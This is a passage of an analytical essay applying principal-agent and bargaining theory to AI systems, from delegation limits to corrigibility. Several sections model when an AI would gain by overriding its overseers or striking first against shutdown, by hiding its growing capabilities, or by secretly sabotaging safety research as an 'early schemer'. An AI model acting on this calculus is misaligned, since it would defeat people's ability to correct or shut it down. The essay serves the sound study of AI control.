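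The AI system's advantage over debaters seems to come mostly from speed and volume. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. But among participants whom the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

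Persuasion is much weaker when the AI system has to wait for an opening and hide what it is doing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, these arguments had moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. A broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support for the proposal by 21 points.

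Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, and those who did changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they used it as much as the others during the study. The researchers kept the chatbot restrained and tested only one issue, so a company that pushed harder might have had more effect.

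An agent that consults its principal is closer to the open conversation than to the covert campaign, because the decision it cares about is already the topic. Both experiments measured ability to persuade rather than incentive, since the researchers told the AI systems what to argue, and neither gave people any power over the system persuading them. But like the judge, people in the open conversation changed their minds even though they could tell the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about something else rated theirs.

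## Delegation: when the principal lets the agent decide

An agent exaggerates or steers because somebody else will make the decision. The council can remove that motive by letting the agent set the water level. With a bias of 0.05, the council's expected loss is 0.0159 if it only listens to the agent and 0.0025 if it delegates. Delegation also reduces the agent's own expected loss to zero, so the agent gains nothing by misleading the council or secretly bypassing it. The agent can also ask about the residents' wishes without having to follow the answer.

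Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better to delegate than to listen as long as the bias isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. At the reservoir this takes only a few lines to prove. If the agent's messages distinguish *N* ranges, the council's expected loss from listening is

$$\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$$

The first term is what the council would lose if the ranges were equal in length, and the second is the extra loss from the bias making them unequal. With two ranges, the second term is already *b*², which is the whole loss from delegating. So the council does better by delegating whenever the agent's messages convey any information. For a small bias, the council loses about *b*/3 by listening but only *b*² by delegating. At a bias of 0.01, these losses are about 0.0033 and 0.0001.

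When the bias reaches 0.25, the agent's messages become worthless, but delegating is still better than ignoring the agent until the bias reaches about 0.29. The council's uncertainty matters just as much. If the council already knew the best level to within a 1.5-metre band, it would lose only 0.0019 by choosing the middle, so it should keep the decision. A larger information advantage for the agent therefore favours delegation, provided the bias doesn't grow with it.

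Delegation's advantage over talk comes from decisions about how much to do. For a yes-or-no decision by a principal with no information of its own, *Accept or Reject* finds that informative talk and delegation lead to the same outcome. If the council always follows the agent's recommendation on whether to open the spillway, the result is the same as if the agent made the decision.

### Keeping a veto

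A nervous council might let the agent propose a level but keep the right to reject it and use a default instead. Dessein found that this veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

Suppose the default is 0.5. If the agent proposed the level it wanted, say 0.53, the council would infer that the best level was 0.48 and refuse. The agent anticipates this, so in one equilibrium it settles for the default when it wants something between 0.5 and 0.6, and asks for 0.7 when it wants something between 0.6 and 0.7. After a request for 0.7, the best level is 0.6 on average, so the council is just willing to agree. The level chosen is therefore never between 0.5 and 0.7. The council's expected loss rises from 0.0025 to 0.0032, even though it never refuses a proposal, because the agent adjusts its proposals to avoid refusal.

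The result depends on the default, though. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) proved that a principal who can choose the default can use a veto to get any outcome compatible with the agent's incentives. With a default of 0.95, the council would accept any lower proposal and refuse one slightly above it, so an agent that wanted more would settle for 0.95. The council's loss is then 0.0023, a little less than without a veto.

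### Setting a limit in advance

The council can get the same result more directly by letting the agent choose any level up to a limit *c*. The limit matters only when the agent wants more than *c*, which happens when the best level is between *c* − *b* and 1. The council would like *c* to be right on average in those seasons:

$$c=\frac{(c-b)+1}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad c=1-b$$

With a bias of 0.05 the limit is 0.95. The agent gets exactly the level it wants in 90% of seasons and has to stop at 0.95 in the rest. The expected losses are

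$$\text{council: } b^2-\tfrac43 b^3\approx 0.0023,\qquad \text{agent: } \tfrac83 b^3\approx 0.0003$$

According to Anesi and Seidmann's *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (2011), Bengt Holmström worked out this case in 1984. Melumad and Shibano later proved that, without payments, no other scheme serves the principal better. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek extended the analysis to more general preferences and found that an unbroken range of permitted choices is best when the principal's and agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned.

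An agent that ignores the arrangement and takes the level it wants has a loss of zero, so its expected gain from acting alone equals its expected loss under the arrangement:

| Bias | Council's loss if it listens | If the agent decides freely | If the agent decides up to the limit | Agent's gain from overriding a council that listens | Agent's gain from breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
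| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.0184 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0408 | 0.0027 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.1008 | 0.0213 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.1733 | 0.0720 |

At a bias of 0.05, the agent would gain about one fifty-fifth as much from breaking the limit as from overriding a council that only listened. But doubling the bias makes the gain from breaking the limit eight times as large, and at a bias of 0.2 it is a fifth of the gain from overriding the council.

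These figures are averages over all seasons, calculated from the model. The agent would gain most from breaking the limit when the best level is 1 and the agent wants 1.05. That gain is 0.01, so a penalty just above it would keep the agent within the limit every season. If the council instead listened and kept to its three levels, the agent would still gain by overriding it in nearly half of all seasons, even with the same penalty.

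The model doesn't specify where such a penalty would come from. It assumes that the limit holds, perhaps because of a mechanical stop on the gates or a court that would punish a breach. The calculation shows only how strongly the agent would be tempted to breach the limit.

The council must also keep its promise to let the agent's choice stand. If the agent sets the level at 0.8, the council can work out that 0.75 would have been best, and will want to correct it. An agent that expected this would treat its choice as just another message, and the two would be back to cheap talk. The council's weakness could help here, because a council that can't easily take back the controls may find the promise easier to keep.

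Choosing the right limit also requires knowing how likely each water level is to be best. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), a principal who doesn't know this does best to guarantee the agent some choices and decide at random how much further freedom to allow. *Random Cap* (2026) also recommends a random limit to protect against the worst case, though its result depends on squared losses and a constant bias. If the council doesn't know the agent's bias or capability either, and more capable agents tend to be more biased, the council can do no better than set one limit for all agents, according to *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026).

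### Less expert agents and combined decisions

The best agent to delegate to may not be the one that knows most. Suppose an agent has the same bias of 0.05 but can tell from the forecast only which ninth of the scale contains the best level. The council permits only the midpoints of these nine bands. The agent would like to be half a metre above the midpoint of the band it identifies, but the next permitted level is 1.1 metres up, so it chooses the midpoint. The council's loss is 0.0010, less than half of its loss with the fully informed agent and the best limit. Anesi and Seidmann prove that, for intermediate biases, the principal always prefers some less informed agent of this kind to a fully informed one with the same bias.

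However, the amateur has more to gain from breaking the rules. It wants half a metre more every season, so ignoring the permitted levels would gain it 0.0025, compared with 0.0003 for the expert. The arrangement that is better for the council therefore puts more strain on enforcement.

A principal can also delegate part of a problem when the agent is too biased to handle all of it. With a single decision, even limited delegation is useless once the bias reaches 0.5, because the best limit then permits only one level. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that combining two decisions makes delegation somewhat useful again, however large the bias. In the earlier example of two repairs, listening to the agent left the council with an expected loss of 0.0556 on each. If the council fixes the total at 1 and lets the agent divide it, the agent has no reason to divide the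 money wrongly because it can't increase the total, and the expected loss on each repair falls to 0.0417.

Letting the agent make one decision may even improve its advice about another. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, found this for complementary decisions, where doing more of one makes doing more of the other more valuable. Suppose larger turbines are worth more when the reservoir is fuller. If the agent chooses the turbines, the council responds differently to its reports about the water, which gives the agent less reason to exaggerate. Alonso found that this can justify sharing control when the two sides' interests conflict only mildly. If the decisions are substitutes, sharing control makes the agent's reports less informative.

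People delegate less readily than they should in theory. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which a worker knew which of three projects was best for the manager. The two wanted the same project in three of the four situations and opposite ones in the fourth. The manager could listen to the worker, delegate the choice, or delegate it after ruling some projects out.

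Managers often kept the decision, and did not clearly delegate more when a conflict was less likely. Those who delegated did rule out more projects when a conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. Listening to workers also worked better than the simplest predictions suggested, because workers lied mainly when interests really conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that Dessein's result can fail when the worker privately knows whether there is a conflict, as in this experiment. It can also fail if the agent is only partly informed or the principal has information of its own, so the council shouldn't apply it to a question that depends on the residents' hay.

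### Real authority without formal authority

A principal may lose control of a decision without delegating it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. A principal with formal authority can always reverse the agent's choice, but won't if the agent is much better informed and the two have similar enough goals.

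In this model, the principal and the agent each try to find out what a set of possible projects would be worth. If the principal succeeds, it picks its own favourite. If only the agent succeeds, the agent proposes *its* favourite, and the principal approves it because picking blindly could lead to a much worse project. If the principal finds out 20% of the time and the agent 90% of the time, the agent's favourite goes ahead in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. If the principal finds out 2% of the time and the agent 99%, it goes ahead in 97% of cases, even though the principal still makes every final decision.

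The wider the gap, the less the agent would gain from taking over the formal right to decide. Suppose the agent's favourite project is worth 1 to it and the council's favourite is worth 0.7. With the smaller gap, formal authority would raise the agent's expected payoff from 0.86 to 0.91. With the larger gap, the agent has little reason to seize formal authority because it already gets its way nearly every time, and its expected payoff would rise only from 0.984 to 0.990.

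This holds only if the agent's proposals are good for the council on average, since otherwise the council would refuse them all. An agent with real authority must therefore still serve its principal tolerably well. Overload and urgency also increase the agent's real authority by leaving the principal less time to investigate, and a much faster agent can cause both.

Aghion and Tirole also give a reason to hand over formal authority deliberately, which is that an agent that fears being overruled has less reason to investigate. With the smaller gap, finding out about the projects is worth 0.80 to the agent if the council can overrule it and 0.86 if the council can't. This benefit also shrinks when the agent learns almost everything anyway.

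### Delegating everything and delegating some things

Trusting an agent with one decision, such as setting a water level, is very different from trusting it with any decision that might come up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what each requires of a principal who is unsure of the agent's beliefs and values.

If the principal and agent share values, the principal should be willing to delegate every decision only if she totally trusts the agent's judgement. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects something to be worth at least some amount, she expects that too. If their values may differ, she also needs near-perfect alignment. Roughly, if she learned what the agent believes and wants, she would have to agree with it about which of any two acts is better.

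The agent at the dam fails this test with a bias of only half a metre. If it had to choose between an automatic rule that always kept the water at the best level for the town and one that always kept it half a metre higher, it would pick the second, so the council should make that choice itself. But the council still gains by letting the agent set the level each season, because the benefit of the agent's knowledge outweighs the harm from its bias.

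Delegating a narrower task can make sense even when the principal and the agent disagree a good deal. In one of the paper's examples, the principal will face a bet on whether it rains. The agent puts the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She is sure that the agent is far too cautious, and that it will rain whenever the agent says 60% and stay dry whenever the agent says 40%. She should let the agent decide whatever the odds, even though it would turn down some bets that she would want to take after hearing its estimate.

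Another example shows the trade-off between the agent's knowledge and its different values. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would open it. Bob sees one value that is not in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would be worth 2.33 to her. But he values whatever is in the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he is sometimes too eager to open it and sometimes too cautious. Letting him decide is therefore worth only 1.92 to her, slightly less than deciding for herself.

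Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's reach, meaning the options it has that the principal lacks. Suppose Alice faces one of three boxes at random, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the last one shut, so she can expect 0.67. Bob has access to the same three and to two more, worth 2.5 and 5. If he is equally likely to face any of the five, he can expect to gain 1.9 for her, so she benefits from delegating even if he keeps as much as 1.2 for himself. In the extreme case, where Bob's worst option is better than Alice's best, she should delegate even if he is trying to harm her. But greater reach can also give the agent access to much worse options. A principal could learn by trial and error whether delegating benefits her, but that becomes less practical as the stakes rise.

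### Whether agency theory covers much smarter agents

When a principal can't see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can often earn more than the minimum it would accept to take the job. Economists call the excess an agency rent. Suppose running the dam would take either 60 or 100 units of an agent's resources, and only the agent knows which. To be sure the agent will run the dam, the council has to offer 100 units, so an agent that needs only 60 earns a rent of 40.

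The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, used research on such rents to criticise a scenario by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In that scenario, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, some come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control. Hanson took this to mean that agency problems would grow so fast with the agents' intelligence that people would end up worse off than without the agents. He objected that economists have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, and that rents are modest even in their models, which usually assume agents that reason perfectly. He thought it far from obvious that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do worse by choosing more capable advisers. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to argue why.

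Christiano replied that the models assume a perfectly rational principal too, so they can't show what happens when only the agent reasons well. He also denied that his scenario needs unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents and save them, until people had become richer but less influential. If people's wealth doubled from 100 to 200 while AI systems accumulated 600, people would have only a quarter of the total. That matters if they care about their share of influence over the future, and it could matter much more in a conflict. Christiano thought the young monarch would lose out when a neighbouring kingdom got much smarter advisers. To keep up, the monarch would have to leave more and more to advisers whose decisions were too complex to follow. Hanson answered that the fear of being outcompeted by richer machines is old and separate from agency problems, and asked for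 a concrete model in which a gap in intelligence makes those problems large.

Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers. They also found that small changes in the models' assumptions can change the conclusions. Rents tend to rise when a task is complex and hard to monitor, which might make them larger for very capable AI systems, but competition between many copies of a system could lower them. The modest rents in existing models are therefore weak evidence against Christiano's scenario, and those models don't support it either.

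Most of the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. A limit on the water level wouldn't stop an agent from diverting a neighbouring river through the turbines if the council had never thought of that. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it is easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards a disastrous act. He suggested that economists may pay little attention to such models because the conclusion is so obvious from the setup.

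Finally, nearly all of this work assumes that someone can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, pointed out that advisers have sometimes deposed their rulers, which economists rarely if ever list among agency problems. A commenter replied that to show that the gap in ability makes things worse, one would need to show that child rulers lose their thrones more often than adult ones. Carlier and Davidson similarly point out that research on limited delegation can show a principal which limits to set for an AI system, but assumes that the system can't break them. They expect that people would soon stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to an agreement, which assumes that people would notice in time and still be able to stop.

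## Trade and conflict when the agent could override the principal

Suppose the agent at the dam doesn't share the town's goals and could lock the council out of the control room. Nobody could force it to keep to a limit on the water level. But the council pays it and sends crews to repair the gates, so it might still do better by dealing with the council than by taking the dam.

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to override the council succeeds, *W* the prize, *F* what the agent has left if it fails, *c* the cost of trying and *V* the value of continued dealing. Overriding pays when

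$$pW+(1-p)F-c>V$$

If dealing with the council is worth 3 a season, and the agent values each season at 0.95 times the one before, then *V* is 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. With a prize of 100, a cost of 5 and nothing left after a failure, overriding pays only if its chance of success is above 65%. That threshold moves a good deal when the other terms change:

| Change to the example | Chance of success above which overriding pays |
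|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| A failed attempt still leaves the agent with 30 | 50% |
| Dealing is worth 4 a season | 85% |
| The struggle would destroy 35% of the prize | Never pays |
| The agent expects the council to replace it after this season | 8% |

Greater power or speed raises *p* and probably lowers *c*, so a widening capability gap makes overriding more attractive unless *V* rises too. A more patient agent isn't necessarily less inclined to override. If the prize is an income of 5 a season, raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the prize's value from 100 to 500 and the value of dealing from 60 to 300. The threshold for overriding falls slightly, to 61%.

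### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect advanced AI systems to be in a situation close to the last row of the table. The law treats an AI system as its developer's property. If the system's goals differ from the developer's, the developer has a reason to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the developer. A system that foresees this has little to lose by striking first.

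In their model, a human "attack" includes shutting the system down or retraining it, and an AI "attack" is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The AI system's payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AI system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects the worst. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

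The two sides could promise not to harm each other, but neither could enforce the promise. If the AI system broke it and won the resulting conflict, no court would remain to punish it, and there might be no people left to seek a remedy.

A legal right not to be deleted does slightly better. In one version, people get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI system, which keeps 1,500. Both sides prefer this arrangement, because the system would get only 1,000 by fighting back and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. But no such right could work if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 at the start. The AI system would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, but the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since everything it gives the AI system comes out of their share.

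### How small contracts could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI system could then buy computing time from people and pay with, say, a vaccine design. Each such deal is a small prisoner's dilemma that a court can resolve:

| | Both sides perform | Only the other side performs | Only this side performs | Neither performs |
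|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff without a court | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Payoff with a court | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each side does better by cheating unless a court makes cheaters pay damages. With that penalty, both sides keep the agreement and each gets a payoff of 3. They can then trade again, whereas an attack ends the trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

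That calculation leaves out discounting. With discounting, even an endless series of trades can be worth less than an attack, contrary to Salib and Goldstein's claim that including it would generally just mean more trades. At a discount factor of 0.95, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 60. The series can exceed the 5,000 from attacking only if the factor is above 0.9994 or each trade is worth more than 250. In the model, an attacker also gets a total of 5,000 however much it earned from trade beforehand, and nothing for what it might later produce with the resources it seized. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the argument works only if trade is worth a lot compared with what an attack would gain.

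Even then, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Let *C* be the total value of peaceful trade to each side. Trading is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will also trade is above

$$\frac{1000}{C-4000}$$

A 17% chance is enough if *C* is 10,000, but the chance must be 99.9% if *C* is 5,001. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights early, while they could still take everything a weak AI system produces. Giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice, which would make it better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is less worried about this kind of problem. He thinks two states could easily coordinate by talking if mutual fear were the only obstacle to peace.

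Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But these studies are about people, who all need food and land and can't copy themselves, so they are weak evidence about a much more capable agent that might one day need nothing from its principal.

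### Comparative advantage

The case for peaceful trade requires the weaker side to have something to sell, which it may have even if the agent is better at everything. For example, an agent might be able to make 100 units of A or 50 units of B in an hour, while a person can make 1 unit of A or 2 units of B. The agent gives up 2 units of A for each unit of B it makes. The person gives up only half a unit of A, so she has a comparative advantage in B.

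If they trade at one A per B, she spends an hour making 2 B and sells them for 2 A, twice as much A as she could have made in that hour. The agent would have had to give up 4 A to make those 2 B itself, so it gains 2 A for each hour she works. Any rate between half an A and 2 A per B benefits both. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI system that cares only about finding prime numbers hires people to look after its servers, because controlling robots to do it would take computing away from finding primes.

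If the agent becomes ten thousand times faster at making both goods, it still gains 2 A per hour of human work, but that gain falls from 2% of its own hourly output to 0.0002%. Salib and Goldstein say that trade generally becomes more valuable as the AI system becomes more powerful. That is true if the system improves mainly at what it values most. An agent that could make 10,000 A or 50 B an hour would gain 398 A from each hour of human work at the same price. If it instead improved mainly at the person's speciality, and could make 100 A or 200 B an hour, it would give up half an A for each B it made, as she does, and would have no reason to trade.

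The example also assumes that the agent's hours are limited. If it can keep adding copies of itself for 10 A an hour each, and each copy makes 50 B an hour, it gives up 0.2 A per B, and the person can't compete with that. Salib and Goldstein reply that something will still be scarce, such as chips or energy. An agent short of chips could hire people, who don't need chips to live. An agent short of energy would rather do the work itself, because people use more energy to do the same job.

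A more basic problem is that the theorem compares trading with leaving each other alone, and doesn't consider whether one side would do better to take the other's resources. If the person's land and energy would yield the agent more than 2 A for each hour she works, the agent gives up more by not taking them than it gains by trading. If they would yield 5 A, it loses 3 A an hour by trading instead of taking them. If seizing the land took a single effort worth 1,000 A, the agent would recover that after 334 hours of her working time. Land can also produce day and night, so if she works eight hours a day, it only has to yield more than two-thirds of an A per hour to be worth more to the agent than her labour.

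The principal could lose the land without violence. The agent will never pay more than 2 A per B, so she can earn at most 4 A an hour. If the agent would pay 5 A for the food, space and energy she needs for each hour of work, it can outbid her for them in an ordinary market. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the wage will be enough to live on.

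### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a very powerful AI system would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this comparison misidentifies the obstacle to trade. Ants could do plenty of useful things for people, such as cleaning pipes, checking foundations for rot or leaving the kitchen, and people can't force them to do most of these.

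She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. Even if the ants wanted $5, they would be cheap compared with a human cleaner, who costs about $35 an hour. Meat ants can strip a 1.5 kg carcass in about three weeks, or roughly 70 g a day, and she guesses that the floor of a small cafeteria collects less than 50 g of crumbs. She thinks people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done or what they would pay, but AI systems and people can talk to each other.

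Even people with no skills can sell the agent their cooperation. If removing them from a site by force would cost the agent 8 and they would leave for 5, both sides do better if it pays them something in between. But the agent would never pay more than force would cost, so if that cost fell to 1, it would pay at most 1.

Grace accepts that humans may one day be less useful to AI systems than talking ants could be to humans. Talking can help two sides find a bargain, but it can't create one if the weaker side has nothing to offer that is worth its upkeep. The ant example shows that a large gap in power doesn't by itself rule out trade, but not that trade would continue once the agent could do every job more cheaply than the principal.

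### What stronger agents would agree to

A peaceful bargain can be bad for the principal even when both sides prefer it to war. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, two sides compete for all the available resources, war would destroy 20% of them, and each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each expects 40% from war, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. If the agent's chance of winning rises to 90%, it expects 72% from war and the principal expects 8%. Peace still saves the 20% that war would destroy, but the principal's share of a peaceful split is now between 8% and 28%.

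*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that an AI system with strong bargaining power and no concern for people can leave them below their baseline payoff, even if it depends on them completely. This can happen if a breakdown in cooperation would hurt them. Suppose a town had 40 before an agent came, and the two now produce 100 together. If cooperation broke down, the agent would get nothing and the damaged town would get 10, so they gain 90 by cooperating. An agent able to claim 90% of that gain would take 81 and leave the town 19. The town would accept because refusing would leave it with 10.

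Salib and Goldstein concede that granting rights cannot help against an AI system so strong that it would lose almost nothing from conflict and gain almost nothing from trade. In that case, they write, "We are dead either way." They also concede that rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful AI system used its earnings to become that strong. Their main remedy is to attach duties to the rights, such as disclosing how the system uses its computing power and not improving itself without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the system gain power, since the breach might do no immediate harm. But such penalties deter only an agent that still values what it could lose.

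They also suggest ways to make conflict less attractive to the agent. An imperfect off switch could be enough. In the first example, the agent needs a 65% chance of success, so a switch that would defeat 40% of attempts would deter it, as long as it can't disable the switch beforehand. People could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI system took over, which would reduce what it gained.

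### When power is shifting

An agent that is weak today may be strong next year, and this shift can cause a conflict that neither side wants. Fearon showed that this can happen even between two states that fully understand each other's strength and motives, because the rising state can't commit to keeping today's bargain once it can demand a better one.

For example, suppose control of the reservoir is worth 1 a season and the discount factor is 0.9, so controlling it forever is worth 10. The agent would win a fight with the council 20% of the time this season and 80% of the time from next season on. The winner keeps the reservoir, and a fight reduces each side's payoff by 1. If the council fights now, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this season. After that, the agent will demand 0.9 a season, the most the council would give up to avoid a fight. Waiting is therefore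 worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the council fights now.

The agent expects only 1 from that fight. Both would do better if it took a quarter of the reservoir's value every season, which would be worth 7.5 to the council and 2.5 to the agent. But next season the agent could get 0.9 instead of 0.25, so the council can't trust it to keep the bargain. In general, the declining side attacks when

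$$\delta p_2-p_1>c(1-\delta)^2$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, *δ* is the discount factor and *c* is the declining side's cost of fighting. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. If the agent's chance rose only from 20% to 22%, the council would have no reason to fight.

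This gives a rising agent a reason to accept limits on its growth. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this may keep the other side from attacking. If the agent could permanently cap its future chance of winning at about 23%, the council would be willing to wait. The agent would get nothing this season and a third of the reservoir's value from then on. That is worth 3 in all, compared with 1 from the fight.

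The council has to be able to verify the cap. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by Debs and Monteiro, who found that a state won't start a military build-up if its rival can see it and has time to respond, because the rival will deter it in advance. In their account, war requires uncertainty about the shift. But the agent may prefer to create that uncertainty. If it could grow unnoticed, it would get 0.9 a season from next season on, worth 8.1 today. Hiding its growth would be better than accepting the cap if it had more than about a 28% chance of escaping notice. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* also warns that people may not know how capable an AI system has become.

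A large first-strike advantage can also rule out a stable bargain. Suppose the agent would win 70% of the time if it struck first and 40% of the time if the council did, and fighting would cost each side 10% of the total. The agent would then need at least 60% of the total to keep the peace and the council at least 50%, so no division would satisfy both. If the agent's chances were instead 60% when it struck first and 45% when the council did, any split that gave the agent between 50% and 55% would work. The first case is probably more likely when the agent is much faster, because it could finish an attack before the council responded.

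Fearon doubts that such advantages cause many wars by themselves. He thinks they more often aggravate other causes by leaving less room for agreement.

### Deals with AI systems that are still weak

If a promise from an agent gaining power is worth little, the principal may do better to bargain before the agent is strong. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes this for AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In terms of the override threshold, a 1% chance of a prize worth 100 is worth only 1. Such a system should also expect its developer to replace it soon, perhaps with one that has different goals. Accepting a modest payment could therefore be its best option.

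In return for payment, the AI system would reveal its hidden goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report security holes. People would gain evidence that could help them prevent a takeover by a later system. Because an AI system can't enforce a contract in court, the developer would pay a foundation whose trustees represented the system's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

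The AI system must also believe that it will get paid. If it puts the chance of payment at 20%, the developer has to offer more than 5 to beat an outside option worth 1. At the same 20%, an AI system with a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 100 by taking over would need an offer of more than 350. Redwood Research adds that an implausibly large offer may be harder to believe.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that breaking one's word is impossible or carries a penalty, and calls it credible if others believe one will follow through. Credibility is hard to achieve with AI systems because, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out, people have a lot of control over what these systems see and believe. An AI system that receives an offer may suspect that the offer is a test designed to expose it.

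*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that this problem may become easier for the systems that matter most. An AI system that does AI research for its developer must know a lot about how people deceive AI systems, and therefore about how hard a given piece of evidence would be to fake. It could even test this by trying to plant false beliefs in a copy of itself. But its developer could also falsify those experiments, and current systems have no source of information they can fully trust.

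The taxonomy therefore favours payments that are quick, irreversible and easy for the AI system to check. A bank balance may be worth little to a system that expects people to confiscate it. People should also prefer to buy things they can check immediately, such as a report of a security hole, which they can test, rather than a promise never to take over, which they can't easily verify. Quick payments suit a system that wants something soon, but one with long-term ambitions would probably want lasting influence, which is harder to promise and riskier to give.

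Even discussing a deal could expose an AI system's hidden goals. The taxonomy suggests telling every system, including those without hidden goals, to negotiate as if it had them and, unless it wants to accept the deal, to say at the end that it is aligned. People would then learn nothing about a system's goals from a failed negotiation.

A developer also can't promise a share of the future on behalf of everyone else, and a deal may be useful only briefly. If capabilities jump suddenly, people may not need a deal with the last system they can control, and the next system may be strong enough to refuse anything they can credibly offer.

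## Designing agents that defer even when they gain nothing from it

An agent that knows what its principal wants, and needs nothing from it, has no practical reason to defer, but its designers may still want it to. In the milder storm at the dam, the agent that was 99% sure of the residents' consent expected 9.4 from opening the gates and only 7.82 from obeying the 80%-accurate council. But if a fault has made the agent's confidence meaningless, and residents would accept only half the time, opening the gates is worth −20 on average and obeying the council is worth −1. Designers who think the chance of such a fault is above about 8% should want the agent to obey, even though the agent expects to do worse by obeying.

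Some researchers have therefore tried to make deference one of an agent's goals, so that it doesn't depend on what the agent gets in return.

### The 2015 criteria

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires at least four things of a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. And it makes sure that people can still correct it, and any agents it creates, as it changes. Repairing and reporting go beyond not resisting, because the agent has to act without being asked.

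To study the problem mathematically, they narrowed it to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent's utility function should lead it to:

1. shut down if someone presses the button;
2. not prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. not press it or cause anyone else to press it;
4. build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues doubt that a designer could make an agent defer when it gains nothing from deferring just by adding penalties for deception to an ordinary goal. The agent would still gain by misleading people, so it would look for deceptions the penalties didn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

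### Compensating the agent for being stopped

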